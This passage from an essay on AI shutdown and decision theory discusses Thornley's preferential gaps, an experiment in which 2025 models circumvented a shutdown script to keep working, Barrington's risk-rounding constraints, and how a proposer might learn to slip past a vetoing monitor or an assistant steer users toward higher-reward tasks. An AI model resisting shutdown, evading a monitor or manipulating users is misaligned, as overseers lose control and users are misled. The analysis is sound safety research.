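Writing the script raises the expected score but lowers the score by 2 no matter when the shutdown comes, so the kind of agent Thornley wants should not write it. Compared with conventional training, the new reward reduced the share of answers that gave up some score to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. When there was little to gain, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. The result is encouraging because the models had seen no questions about chances like these in training, but their answers were still about imaginary shutdowns.

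Thorstad objects that such agents sacrifice too much performance. If running until evening would let the robot deliver a thousand parcels instead of six, it is still meant to choose noon about half the time. Like the smoker who treated the length of her life as fixed, it ignores the effect of its choice on how long it will run. This is a mistake for an agent that cares only about its total score, but Cullen and colleagues intend it, because an agent of that kind would have a reason to resist shutdown. The robot loses little performance when it has no say in how long it runs, but it could lose a lot if its job includes deciding when to ask for more time.

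Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. An agent may prefer to keep working and yet prefer to stop once someone asks it to, just as his dog drops things it would rather eat when told to. He cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading 2025 models often got around a shutdown script to continue a task. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0 and 2 per cent of trials for two of the models, but only to 72 per cent for the third, Grok 4. Training an agent to respect requests might be enough, but only if the training succeeds. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the agent's other goals turn out wrong.

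Further training with a conventional reward might remove the preferential gaps. In the October experiments, such training lowered Qwen3-14B's variety score to 0.03, from 0.23 before any fine-tuning. Coherence penalties could also remove the gaps, because a test that treats every choice as a ranking can wrongly count a gap as an inconsistency, as it would with Maya's contracts. A developer who wanted to use both methods would have to limit the penalties to choices between trajectories of the same length.

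### Constraints that no gain can outweigh

Another approach to shutdown keeps the agent's preferences about running time complete but puts obedience first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does this with lexicographic utilities, so that no amount of progress on a task can outweigh a shutdown instruction. Such preferences violate Continuity, as do those of the robot that puts pedestrian safety before any gain in speed. But that robot might never leave the depot, because every journey carries some risk to pedestrians.

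*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a constraint that allows small risks. The agent calculates how seriously each act is expected to violate its duties, rounds the result, and compares acts by value only if their rounded results are tied. A 1 per cent chance of killing one person might round to zero, but the same chance of killing a billion people would not. Barrington's main argument for such constraints is that an AI that wants to kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have discovered a good reason to kill them.

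This rounding violates Independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. He has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

| Act | The next chamber is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

Ronnie's duty would forbid him to pull the trigger if he knew the next chamber was loaded, and he would have no reason to pull it if he knew the chamber was empty. But while he doesn't know, the risk is small enough to round to zero, and he should pull the trigger because he might save many lives.

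So Ronnie can have a reason to avoid information. He would pay a dollar to stop someone from telling him which chamber was loaded, even though he could keep the dollar and pull the trigger whatever he heard. Barrington replies that money pumps show only that an agent gets a worse outcome than it could have had, whereas an agent with duties doesn't judge its acts by outcomes alone. This is a good defence of Ronnie's rationality, but designers should still worry about an AI that would rather not know what harm it might cause.

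A second difficulty is that many small risks can add up to a large one. If Ronnie is allowed to take a 1 per cent risk of killing someone, he might take it a hundred times. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent takes more risks. Designers would also have to define the duties carefully, since the agent will have a reason to look for loopholes.

Barrington argues that training needn't remove the constraint, because designers can include it in the reward. They could penalise a medical system for prescribing a headache pill with a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. The system would then get the most reward by keeping the constraint. Alternatively, one part of the system could propose actions and another could veto those that are too risky. But if developers later rewarded only good results, the first system would learn to take forbidden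 risks when those risks produced them, and the second would have an incentive to find harmful actions that the vetoing part would miss.

### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to a more basic assumption, that developers should combine people's preferences into one utility function for an AI to maximise. Combining preferences hides disagreements about values, and it can rank options that people want to leave unranked. Suppose Maya asks an assistant whether to choose law or the orchestra. An assistant with a complete ranking of careers might steer her towards law before she had formed any preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it should instead follow the norms of a good assistant, which in this case might mean helping her compare the two lives. Other systems would follow norms suited to their roles, and the people affected would negotiate those norms.

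Such an assistant can still be coherent within each task. Andrews also recommends testing a model in one role at a time, so his penalties are compatible with this view. The problem comes when designers add up rewards across tasks. If R(s, c) is the reward for reaching state s in context c, the assistant's total is

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ).

An AI assistant that can earn 9 points for summarising an article and only 4 for completing a tax return would have a reason to talk its user out of the tax return. Changing its goals for each task doesn't remove this incentive, because the assistant can still earn a higher total from some tasks than from others.

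Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extending Thornley's idea from shutdown times to tasks. The assistant would have complete preferences about how to carry out any fixed schedule of tasks, but preferential gaps between different schedules. If asked to prepare a tax return, it would try to do it well, but it would have no preference between being given that task and being asked for a summary. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such preferences into large systems. Even if developers succeeded, later training on total reward would lead the assistant to prefer some tasks again if it could influence what users asked for. A simpler tool that stops after each task and can't influence the next one would face much less of this pressure.
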